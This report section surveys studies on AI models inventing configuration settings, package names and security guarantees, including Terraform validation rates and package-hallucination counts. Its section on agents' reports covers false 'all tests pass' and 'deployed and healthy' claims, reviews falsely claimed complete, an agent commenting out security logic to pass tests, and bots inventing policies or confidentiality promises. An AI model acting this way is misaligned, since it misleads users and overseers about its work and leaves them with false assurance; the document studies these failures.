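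Strict checking also needs a complete list of valid names. The old `kubectl` check lacked one, so a stricter version would have blocked correct files. Strict parsing would have made the 2013 bug in the password-quality module more disruptive, because the module would have refused to run when it mistook a valid option for an unknown one, but somebody would have noticed the bug immediately.

Developers can meet most of these objections without giving up strictness. Both `sshd` and nginx can check a configuration file before a restart, so an error need not interrupt the service. The OpenSSH client's `IgnoreUnknown` option lets users list unknown names to tolerate, and any other unknown name still causes an error. PostgreSQL rejects unknown names under a reserved prefix and leaves other prefixes free for applications. For security settings, it seems better to reject unknown names by default and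 allow explicit exceptions, because users who need an exception can add one, but those who don't realise a setting is invented would not know to turn on stricter checking.

Strict parsing cannot catch an invented file or environment variable that no program reads. Claude Code could reject every unknown entry in its settings file and still never open `.claudeignore`, and programs that receive an invented environment variable have no reason to look for it. Strict parsing also cannot check whether a valid setting does what the user wanted. If a user asks for a minimum of 14 characters and a model writes `minlen = 8`, a strict parser will accept the line.

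## How often generated configurations contain invented settings

Invented settings are easy to count when a program rejects unknown settings, because each rejection produces an error message that includes the setting's name. Most measurements therefore come from such programs, and the best come from Terraform. These counts mainly cover inventions that a user would soon discover, and they miss settings that a program silently ignores, because those produce no error message.

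### Terraform files written by GPT-4o

The most detailed count is by Nekrasov and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write a Terraform file for each of 458 plain-English descriptions of cloud systems from an existing test called IaC-Eval. They checked each file in two ways. In technical validation, Terraform worked out what the file would create, which exposes unknown names and missing values. In intent validation, a policy written for that task tested whether the planned system contained what the description asked for. The researchers had to repair IaC-Eval first, because only 59% of its reference answers passed Terraform's planning step, and 117 of the policies contained errors or accepted only one way of writing the file.

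Technical validation rejected 288 of GPT-4o's files (62.9%). Another 46 passed but did not match the request, and 124 (27.1%) passed both checks. The rejected files produced 774 separate errors, up to 17 in one file.

Nekrasov and colleagues sorted the errors by when they come to light and by what the model did wrong. Syntax errors break the rules of the Terraform language. Schema errors conflict with the list of resources and arguments allowed by the provider, Terraform's plug-in for a particular cloud. Runtime errors involve problems such as missing files, and intent errors appear only in files that Terraform accepts. Schema errors made up about 94% of the technical errors and syntax errors only 1.5%, so GPT-4o wrote the language well but often used names that the provider does not define.

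| What the model did wrong | Technical errors | Intent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Factual incorrectness: used something invalid, nonexistent or outdated | 503 (65.0%) | 10 (23.8%) |
| Incompleteness: left out something necessary | 205 (26.5%) | 12 (28.6%) |
| Contextual reasoning failure: chose or combined real elements wrongly | 54 (7.0%) | 20 (47.6%) |
| Structural deficit: broke the form of the language | 12 (1.5%) | 0 |

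The researchers found 309 arguments, 102 blocks (groups of nested settings) and 44 resource types that never appeared as deprecated in the provider's change history. These 455 invented names make up 59% of the technical errors.

Some of the 455 are probably real names in the wrong place, as in the paper's sample error. Terraform rejected `set_identifier` in a resource for Amazon's domain-name service, although it is a real argument of that resource. GPT-4o most likely wrote it inside a nested block that does not accept it. The user gets an error message either way, but can fix a misplaced argument by moving it instead of replacing it.

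The 59% is a share of errors. Because a single file can contain many invented names, the study does not establish how many of the 458 files contained at least one.

### The effect of supplying documentation

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o would invent less when given relevant documentation. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents for text relevant to a request and adds it to the prompt. The simplest version split the documentation for 199 Amazon resource types into passages of up to 1,500 characters and added the five closest matches. A more structured version stored each resource as a network of linked entries for its arguments, blocks and examples. It found the relevant resources and gave the model an organised list of what each one requires and permits. Later versions refined the choice of optional settings or added related resources.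 These comparisons used 457 of the tasks.

| Added to the prompt | Passed technical validation | Matched the intent, among files that passed | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Passages of documentation | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Structured list | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Structured list with relevant optional settings | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| The same, using model-written descriptions to find them | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
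| The same, plus related resources | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a technical validation rate of 75.3%, but its results show that 75.3% is the intent rate of the method with the highest overall success. That method's technical rate was 83.2%.

Documentation reduced factual errors from about 500 with no help to 136 with plain passages and 61 with the first structured list. The version that added related resources used the longest prompts, averaging about 3,500 tokens compared with 175 for the bare request. It solved some complex tasks that the others failed, but it added needless resources to simple ones.

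Including documentation in the prompt raised validity much more than the match with intent. The researchers had given the model the relevant part of the fixed list of arguments that the provider accepts. But whether a file does what the user wanted depends on choices that the list does not settle, such as which of two similar resources to use or which extra resources the system needs. Nekrasov and colleagues call this difference the "Correctness-Congruence Gap".

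Some of the gap may come from the test itself. In one example, the user asked for a serverless cluster for Kafka, a messaging system, with three broker nodes. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary cluster, and the researchers counted this as a failure. But Amazon's serverless version does not let customers choose the number of brokers, so the request partly contradicted itself. In another example, GPT-4o failed because it left out the line `tier = "WebServer"`, even though Terraform uses that value by default. Better documentation would not remove failures like these.

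With documentation, the number of files that were valid and matched the request more than doubled, from 124 to 286. The share of valid files that matched the request hardly changed. As the number of valid files grew, the number that were valid but wrong therefore rose too, from 46 to 94, or from about one task in ten to one in five. These files are more worrying for false assurance than invalid ones, since Terraform would at least have warned the user about an invalid file.

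The study tested only one model, now old, on one cloud. It also identified technical errors from Terraform's own messages, so these would not include an invented setting that Terraform accepts, such as a tag labelled `encrypted`.

### Newer models and the wrong provider version

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested seven models on 17 of the IaC-Eval tasks, all involving storage, encryption keys or private networks. Each task had six prompts, with or without an example and with varying amounts of information about security. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing 510 files. In this table, a file is valid if it passed `terraform validate`, which checks names and structure. The last column shows how many files also passed `terraform plan`, which works out the changes Terraform would make.

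| Model | Valid | Valid and passed planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 40.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 16.1% |

The last column is the fairer comparison with GPT-4o's 37.2%, because Nekrasov and colleagues also required files to pass planning. It suggests that the larger models have improved, but we can't tell by how much, because the new test has far fewer tasks and a third of its prompts listed the attributes that the file needed. Also, 346 of the 413 planning failures were unrelated to invented settings and occurred because the file declared a variable without giving it a value.

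Files that failed validation fell into three classes:

- **Missing references.** Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 mostly failed by referring to resources that the file never declared. GPT-5.4 also wrote pairs of resources that each depended on the other, which Terraform cannot create.
- **Wrong provider version.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, WizardCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder used arguments and blocks that did not fit the version of the Amazon provider in use.
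- **Broken structure.** CodeLlama and Magicoder often wrote text that Terraform could not parse at all.

Vargas and colleagues do not give a count for each class, so their study provides no rate of invention for the newer models.

The wrong-version class may also contain some inventions. The paper's example is a `versioning_configuration` block inside a storage bucket, which it describes as syntax that version 4 of the provider removed. But in the older provider, the block inside the bucket was called `versioning`, and `versioning_configuration` belongs to a separate resource introduced in version 4. A model that puts `versioning_configuration` inside the bucket has combined a new name with an old location, which was never valid. Nekrasov and colleagues would probably have counted this as a hallucination, so whether a setting is classed as outdated or invented depends partly on how closely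 researchers examine it.

Valid files were often insecure. Vargas and colleagues scanned the files for known weaknesses with Trivy and Checkov. They compared 134 of Claude Opus 4's valid files at each level of security detail in the prompt. When the prompt did not mention security, four passed Trivy and none passed Checkov. When it named the exact checks, 124 passed Trivy and 31 passed Checkov. WizardCoder's files were valid nearly as often, but even with the detailed prompt, one of 121 passed Trivy and none passed Checkov.

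A system can fail Checkov without being dangerous. The checks that failed most often were for event notifications and a copy of the data in a second region, which many systems do not need. The scan results may also understate problems, because the scanners examined only valid files, and the models' files often failed validation on the tasks with the most complex encryption and network logging.

### Real settings that are unsafe

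In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) identified 89 patterns of insecure code in public files for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that configure servers. They turned each pattern into a scenario that steered a model towards the same mistake, for example by asking it to protect passwords with SHA1, an outdated algorithm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each produced secure output in 7% of the scenarios.

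The researchers then added the word "secure" to the requests. According to the body of the paper, at most 19% of the outputs were secure, while the abstract gives 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. Still, 44% of GPT-4o's outputs and 34% of Gemini's had a weakness but no warning about it.

Firouzi and colleagues designed every scenario to provoke insecure code, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary requests. The researchers also defined weakness broadly, counting comments such as "TODO" that could alert an attacker to unfinished work.

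The weaknesses were mostly real settings with unsafe values. In one scenario, the user supplied a file containing `gpgcheck=0`, which stops a server from checking the signatures on software it downloads, and asked for secure new code. GPT-4o left the check off and gave no warning. The name `gpgcheck` is correct and 0 is a permitted value, so a validator would accept the line. A reader who knows the setting can see that the protection is off. An invented line such as `verify_all_packages=1` would be harder to spot, because it looks like an enabled protection.

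### Functions, parameters and flags

Models also commonly invent details in code that calls online services. A web API is a set of addresses, called endpoints, where a program can send requests, and each endpoint accepts certain parameters. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 395 tasks, one for every endpoint of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The model sees a task description and the start of a line of JavaScript, which it must complete from memory. The researchers run the result in a simulated environment and compare the request with the service's official specification.

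A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), applied the test to 24 open models. Among those that produced working code, an average of 31% of answers used an endpoint that did not exist. When the researchers supplied the correct endpoint, 39% of answers contained at least one undefined parameter. They suggest the second figure is higher because the model must use an endpoint it may not know. On 28 tasks from real GitHub projects, the figures were lower, at 29% and 20%, perhaps because developers mostly use popular endpoints that also appear often in training data.

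These models are old, and the count includes misspelled names. The requests also never reached the real services, so the study does not show how many invented parameters a service would have rejected and how many it would have ignored.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, measured the same problem in Python libraries. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, programming problems from three existing tests. Depending on the model and the test, between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used library features that did not exist. These figures are based on a broad definition, which also counts passing the wrong type of data to a real function.

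The evidence on invented command flags is weaker. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that 35.9% of the commands a security-testing agent generated were invalid. Some used nonexistent parameters, but others lacked required options or ran programs that stopped to wait for input, so the rate for invented flags must be lower.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested how models respond when the user supplies the false name. The study gave 17 open models 270 impossible requests, some for mathematically impossible tasks and others that named something fictional. One request asked how to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, a made-up flag for a "hardened runtime" in the Rust language, and 16 of the 17 models answered as if the flag existed. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B wrote that the flag required a special version of the compiler, gave the commands to install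 that version and added a table of common problems and fixes.

Larger models did somewhat better when a request named a plausible but nonexistent package, flag or other feature. The smallest models invented something in 88% of answers and the largest in 61%. The wording of the request also made a difference. Across all 270 requests, models invented something 64% of the time when asked for internal documentation, compared with 43% or 44% when the request came from a learner or was phrased as a quick question.

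These rates are far above what an ordinary user would see, because every request contained a trap. Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and about 5% of those answers contained an invention. This test is closer to everyday use, although its tasks were short and all the models were open.

### How many inventions a validator catches

Terraform catches nearly all invented argument names, except in free-form fields such as tags. Checks are less reliable where no complete list of valid names exists.

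Python is a harder case because an object's type may not be known until the program runs. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of the invented library features, depending on the tool, the model and the test. From a manual review, the researchers estimated that such tools could never catch more than 48.5% to 77%. The 85% result is above that limit, so the two ranges cannot describe the same set of errors. The tools also raised false alarms, and on one test, half of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged contained no error.

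*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a checker that compares each flag in a shell command with the program's help text before the command runs. The checker caught 91.6% of invalid flags but raised false alarms on 10% of valid commands, because it had failed to extract some real flags from the help text. Leaving the most ambiguous kind of flag unchecked reduced that rate to 7%.

Althoubi made the invalid flags by altering real commands, so the study measures how well the checker catches invalid flags, not how often models invent them. Althoubi also confirmed that a flag was invalid by checking that it was absent from the same help text that the checker reads, so the 91.6% catch rate is not a fully independent test. It mostly reflects the share of programs with help text that the checker could use, which was 91.1%.

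Another approach, constrained decoding, prevents invalid names by blocking any token that would take the answer outside the official specification. When Maninger and colleagues applied this to web requests, invented endpoints and parameters fell to zero. The share of fully correct answers roughly tripled from 13%, so many requests were still wrong.

Dasu and colleagues give the best indication of how much gets past validators. Of the answers that invented something in response to a plausible fictional name, 77% would have failed when the user tried to install, import or compile the code. In another 18%, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it in a comment, a function name or the explanation. This code runs without errors, and its only fault is a false description of what it does.

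No published study appears to count separately the invented security settings that software silently accepts, which matter most for false assurance. The 18% covers every kind of fictional feature, and the users in that study had supplied the names themselves. Vaidya and colleagues come closest, since they counted invented lines in a password-policy file that still works with those lines in it. They warn that invented settings can undermine access controls, and they checked each file against a correct version. But their count does not measure how often an invented line replaced a rule the user had requested. Measuring this would mean asking models for specific protections, loading their answers into software that ignores unknown names, and attempting what each protection should have blocked.

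## Invented guarantees in security advice and in assistants' own reports

Software can reject an invented setting but not an invented guarantee, so a reader has to check the guarantee against official documentation, a record of what happened or the system's behavior. Researchers have measured false guarantees in security advice and in coding agents' reports on their own work. The evidence for support bots and companion chatbots consists of incidents and complaints.

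### Advice about trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, so that even a compromised operating system should not be able to read the data inside. *Red-Teaming Claude Opus and ChatGPT-based Security Advisors for Trusted Execution Environments* (Mukherjee, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as advisers on two such technologies. Intel's SGX lets a program create its own isolated area, called an enclave. Arm's TrustZone divides the whole system into a normal world and a single secure world that runs services such as key storage and payments.

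A model can generate advice that puts the isolation boundary in the wrong place, such as the claim that TrustZone gives each app its own enclave. A developer who believed this would underestimate how much other code can affect the app's keys.

A model can also overstate what attestation proves. Attestation is the process by which a processor proves to an outside party which code is running in an enclave, but it does not prove that the enclave's secrets are safe. Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, could extract data even from SGX enclaves running the right code by exploiting the way the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

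The remaining failure is the invented mitigation, such as a patch, configuration setting or vulnerability catalogue number that does not exist. An engineer may copy it into a runbook, the written procedure a team follows to set up or repair a system.

People also overestimate trusted execution environments without a model's help. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an audit of a feature that processes WhatsApp messages in these environments so that not even Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can read them. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that broke this guarantee, and Meta fixed them. They warn that any input the attestation does not measure can become a vulnerability. An adviser who says that attestation is enough to prove a system secure gives a team a reason to skip such an audit.

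Mukherjee wrote 208 prompts in six groups, made five paraphrases of each and sampled five answers to every paraphrase. Security experts graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, giving 0 to 2 points for each of seven qualities, including accuracy, completeness, groundedness (not inventing patches or settings) and a suitable expression of doubt. Every group of prompts averaged above 10 out of 14. That average can hide a dangerous answer, because one that invents a patch could get no points for accuracy or groundedness and still score 10.

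The overconfident-error rate is more informative here. It counts wrong answers that include no expression of doubt and no instructions for checking them.

| Group of prompts | Number of prompts | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the technologies work | 40 | 3% | 1% |
| Attestation and keys | 36 | 5% | 2% |
| What an attacker can do | 32 | 2% | 1% |
| Mitigations | 44 | 2% | 8% |
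| How known attacks work | 32 | 3% | 9% |
| Requests for help with an attack | 24 | 3% | 7% |

Claude made fewer of these errors than ChatGPT when explaining the technologies, but more when recommending mitigations. Claude's 8% rate for mitigations is the more worrying figure for false assurance, since people are most likely to copy that kind of answer into a procedure.

Mukherjee does not report how often each type of failure occurred. Before any safeguards, ChatGPT failed on 17% of prompts overall and Claude on 14%. A prompt counted as a failure if any of its 25 answers failed, so someone who asks a question once would see a false guarantee less often than that.

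The study breaks down transfer by type. Transfer is the share of prompts causing a failure in one model that also cause it in the other.

| Failure | From ChatGPT to Claude | From Claude to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced isolation boundary | 2% | 5% |
| Overclaimed attestation | 1% | 8% |
| Invented mitigation | 9% | 2% |
| Misread output from a tool | 3% | 12% |

The abstract's figure of 12.02%, the highest of these rates, is for models that misread the output of a tool they had called. The three false guarantees all transferred less often. The figure also rests on very few cases. If Claude's rate of this failure matched its overall rate of 14%, then 12% of its failures would be three or four prompts.

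Mukherjee concludes from the low rates that a second model could cheaply catch many of the first one's errors. That is plausible, but the study gave both models the same questions and did not ask either to review the other's answers. A model that answers correctly on its own might still accept a confident false statement when shown one.

Mukherjee then added safeguards around the models: a filter that blocked requests for help with attacks, a search step that put official documents into the prompt, a template that made the model state its assumptions, and automatic checks for risky claims. Together they reduced failures by 80.62%, from 17% to 2% of prompts for ChatGPT and from 14% to 4% for Claude. The filter alone cut Claude's rate to 7%, so part of the reduction may come from giving attackers fewer dangerous answers rather than giving defenders fewer false guarantees.

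The sample does not support rates reported to two decimal places. The paper reports 5,200 model calls, exactly enough for one model to answer each of 208 prompts 25 times, and does not explain how this total covers two models. It also omits the number of graders and how often they agreed. The study is good evidence that leading models sometimes give false guarantees in a specialised field, but its exact rates are uncertain.

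### Agents' reports on their own work

A coding agent usually ends a task with a short report on what it changed and checked. Many users read the report instead of the changes, and a later agent may rely on it too, so a false claim in it, such as "all tests pass", is an invented guarantee about the agent's own work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in real use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports, each from a different session in a public collection of developers' conversations with agents, and compared each report's claims with the record of the agent's commands and their output. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported. This definition is broad and covers both a miscounted to-do list and a repair that does not work.

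To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers studied 339 other claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In 6.2%, it had misreported the result of a check. One agent ran Biome, a program that looks for errors in code, but filtered the output down to a line about the number of files and then reported "All clean." A later check revealed a formatting error, and the researchers found that this line can appear even when Biome detects problems.

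Another agent sent a fix to a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from the previous version, which was still running because the new one had not started. If the fix had been a security patch, the service would have stayed vulnerable while its owner believed it was patched.

In both cases the agent had done real work and run a real check, which makes such reports hard to doubt. In 16.5% of the claims, an agent treated a limited result as proof of a larger one. For instance, an agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for its host program and assured the user that the real program would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

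Tests that an agent writes for itself are weak evidence for a similar reason. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering programs that agents had completed but that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own check calculation shared an error or untested assumption. An agent that invents a security setting could make the same mistake by writing a test that only looks for the setting's name in the file.

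An agent's report that tests pass can also be true and still leave the user worse off. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that got failing tests to pass by removing the program's protection. It commented out security logic, which means it marked those lines so that the program would skip them.

These errors are hard to find even with the full record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, the reports and the records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found about 60% of them, and 87% when they also gave it their list of typical errors.

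Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's behaviour. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This percentage cannot be compared directly with the 37.24% figure, because it is a share of developers' complaints and the earlier figure is a share of reports. It also leaves out false reports that developers believed.

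Tang and colleagues found that complaints became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving inaccurate reports grew. That growth is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Complaints involving inaccurate reports are more common with command-line agents than with those built into a code editor, and command-line sessions made up more of the data over time. Within each group, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

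### Security reviews that agents did not finish

An agent's report can be false about what it examined as well as what it built. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a security review of 100 Terraform files. Each task contained one to four planted defects. The defect in the Terraform files was a fraud-detection alarm whose response had been switched off, so the control was present but did nothing.

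Eleven models did each of the five tasks 20 times. A twelfth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused the three tasks that involved code and did the other two, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers recorded everything each agent read, and counted a file as opened if one line unique to it reached the model. Even by this lenient measure, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
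|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Agent left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader with a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs came from a task whose defects were especially hard to find. Their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete, while readers of reviews falsely reported as complete were in effect told that nobody needed to look again.

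The agent could open a file without checking it. In a separate trial, the researchers asked a model to sign off a mathematical proof that contained a faulty step. In some of its reports, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and said it had checked every line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model had recalled a familiar argument instead of reading the one it was given. A model reviewing a configuration file might likewise mistake an invented setting for the real one it resembles, although the study did not test this.

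The researchers also compared agents that had to work alone with agents that had to share the work among subagents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the task. Subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. The paper emphasises this second increase, but far fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents. As a share of all runs, misleading reviews fell from 46% to about 31%, so a user would have been better off with subagents.

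These percentages come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found a very different result with small projects and one-line instructions. It tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on tasks that offered a shortcut that looked like finished work. In 12 attempts, most combinations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Agents may well report small jobs honestly and large, tedious ones badly, because a large job takes much more work to finish but no more work to claim as finished. The two studies also measured different behaviour, so the size of the job is only one possible explanation.

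In six test conversations from the same set of assays, the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went along with the user every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did. A user who wrongly believes a protection exists may therefore have that belief confirmed or corrected, depending on the agent.

Reports of failure seem more reliable than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted or failed to support nine reports, all of which claimed the job was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6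 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Developers of these models acknowledge the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic also states that Claude Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the faults it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. Smyth and colleagues do not quote rates from any of these documents, so the better measurements are still their own tests and Yang and colleagues' study of real sessions.

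### Support bots and companion chatbots

Customers of an online service usually have no record of commands to check a chatbot's statement against. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support, and Fortune reported that the reply, signed "Sam", called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email also said that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

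Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, wrote that customers were free to use several machines. In his statement, quoted in NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*, he added that the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. Some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions, and Cursor apologised, as the SANS Institute noted.

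Cursor's bot presented what was probably a fault as a protection, and a customer who accepted that explanation had no reason to report the fault. Nobody is known to have lost a protection in this case. The explanation was easy to believe because services do restrict logins for security and Cursor had changed its session security. Cursor's staff could correct it within days because the customer who received the email posted it publicly and other users recognised the problem.

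False promises of confidentiality are harder to discover. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups filed a complaint about therapy-themed chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, where users create characters for others to talk to. One character told a user that "of course everything you say to me is confidential", but the companies' terms and privacy policies allowed them to use what people typed for many purposes, including marketing and product development. The groups sent the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards across the country (Consumer Federation of America, 2025).

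The complaint comes from campaigning organisations and does not measure how often the characters made such promises. Its central point is easy to verify, however, because anyone can compare the promise with the privacy policy. One character it names, "Therapist: I'm a licensed CBT therapist", had exchanged 46 million messages, according to Slashdot's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior', Digital Rights Organizations Say*, a repost of a 404 Media article. That number shows that the character was heavily used, but it doesn't show how many people asked about confidentiality or believed the answer.

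A negative test is little use against this kind of guarantee, because users cannot see whether the company later uses their chatbot conversations for marketing. They also cannot take back what they have already disclosed. Whatever the company's legal responsibility for the character's words, most users can check only the privacy policy, and a character that sounds like a therapist gives them a reason not to read it.

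No published study appears to have measured how often chatbots recommend nonexistent privacy settings to ordinary users, for example on a phone or a social network. Someone sent to a menu item that does not exist will probably notice. But if the chatbot names a real switch and invents its effect, for instance by claiming that turning off personalised advertising stops an app from collecting location data, the person will find the switch, turn it off and see nothing wrong. A study that counted only missing menu items would overlook this second error, which is more likely to leave someone with false assurance.

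## How often models name packages that do not exist

Invented packages are easier to count than invented guarantees because anyone can look up a package name in a public registry. Published rates of invented packages still range from below 1% to above 60%, even for ordinary requests. Part of that range reflects real differences between models, and the rest comes from how researchers worded their prompts, what they counted as a package name, and which denominator they used.

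### From a prompt to a rate

Researchers measure the rate by giving a model many programming requests, extracting the package names from its answers and looking up each name in the registry.

Package names are hard to extract from model output. An install command such as `pip install requests` names a package directly, but Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues found such commands in only about 7% of the output they collected for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). Import lines are more common, but they contain module names, which do not always match package names, as with `google.protobuf`. Researchers can ask the model which packages its code needs or use a lookup table to convert module names to package names, and the choice affects the result.

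A name counts as hallucinated only if it was not in the registry when the model answered, so the date of the check also matters. Researchers who use a package list older than the answer will wrongly count real packages added in between as hallucinated, and those who check much later will miss invented names that somebody has since registered.

They can then calculate either of two rates:

mention-level rate = hallucinated package references / all package references

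generation-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated reference / all answers

The mention-level rate measures how often a package name that a model gives is false, and the generation-level rate measures how often an answer contains at least one false name. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of which name three packages each while the rest name none. If it invented 6 of those 120 references, and the six fall in four answers, its mention-level rate is 5% and its generation-level rate is 4%. Suppose another model names ten packages in each of 100 answers and invents 50 of the 1,000, spread over 40 answers. Its mention-level rate is also 5%, but its generation-level rate is 40%.

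### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open ones. Half of their prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They had a language model write the other half from descriptions of popular packages, as requests for code that would do the same jobs. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two wrote only Python, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

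The researchers then showed each model the code it had written and asked which packages the code needed. They also repeated the original request and asked which packages would help. They checked the package names in the replies and in any install commands against lists of every package on PyPI and npm on January 10, 2024.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists, including 205,474 distinct names. Counting repeated mentions, an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were not on the lists, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate. The paper gives this as 3.59% overall, but its detailed results show that 3.59% is the rate for Python alone. The JavaScript rate was 4.00%, and the combined rate is about 3.8%.

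Bar Lanyado had earlier measured much higher rates for two of the same models, 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% in Python and do not explain the difference.

The wording of the 2024 study's prompts may have encouraged models to invent packages. A reply to a request for packages had to begin with a package name, so a model was not allowed to answer that the task needed none. It might instead name a module from Python's standard library, such as `os` or `math`, which comes with the language but is not on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* measured the effect of counting these modules as inventions, using eight small models that had to reply with a list of packages. Counting them raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%, and under one of the defenses it added 9.4 percentage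 points. Nobody has recalculated the 2024 rates with standard modules excluded.

Spracklen and colleagues also checked two possible sources of the invented Python names. Only 0.17% were names of packages that had disappeared from PyPI, and another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages.

### Names that recur

Registering an invented package name is only useful to an attacker if models generate that name again. To measure how often they do, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times, on four models and in Python only. The same false name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back all ten times. It never came back in 39%.

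These percentages apply only to prompts that had already produced a nonexistent package, so they do not predict how a model will respond to a new request. Some of the repetition may also be due to the temperature setting. In the main experiment, the open models listed packages at a temperature of 0.01, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words, and the repeat test may have used the same setting.

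Of the distinct invented names, 81% each appeared in the output of only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same families and probably shared training data.

### Five models in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts through five newer models, collecting 199,840 answers. The results below come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026 after a new check of the names against the live registries. The first three columns show mention-level rates, and the fourth shows the generation-level rate.

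| Model | Both languages | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invention | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

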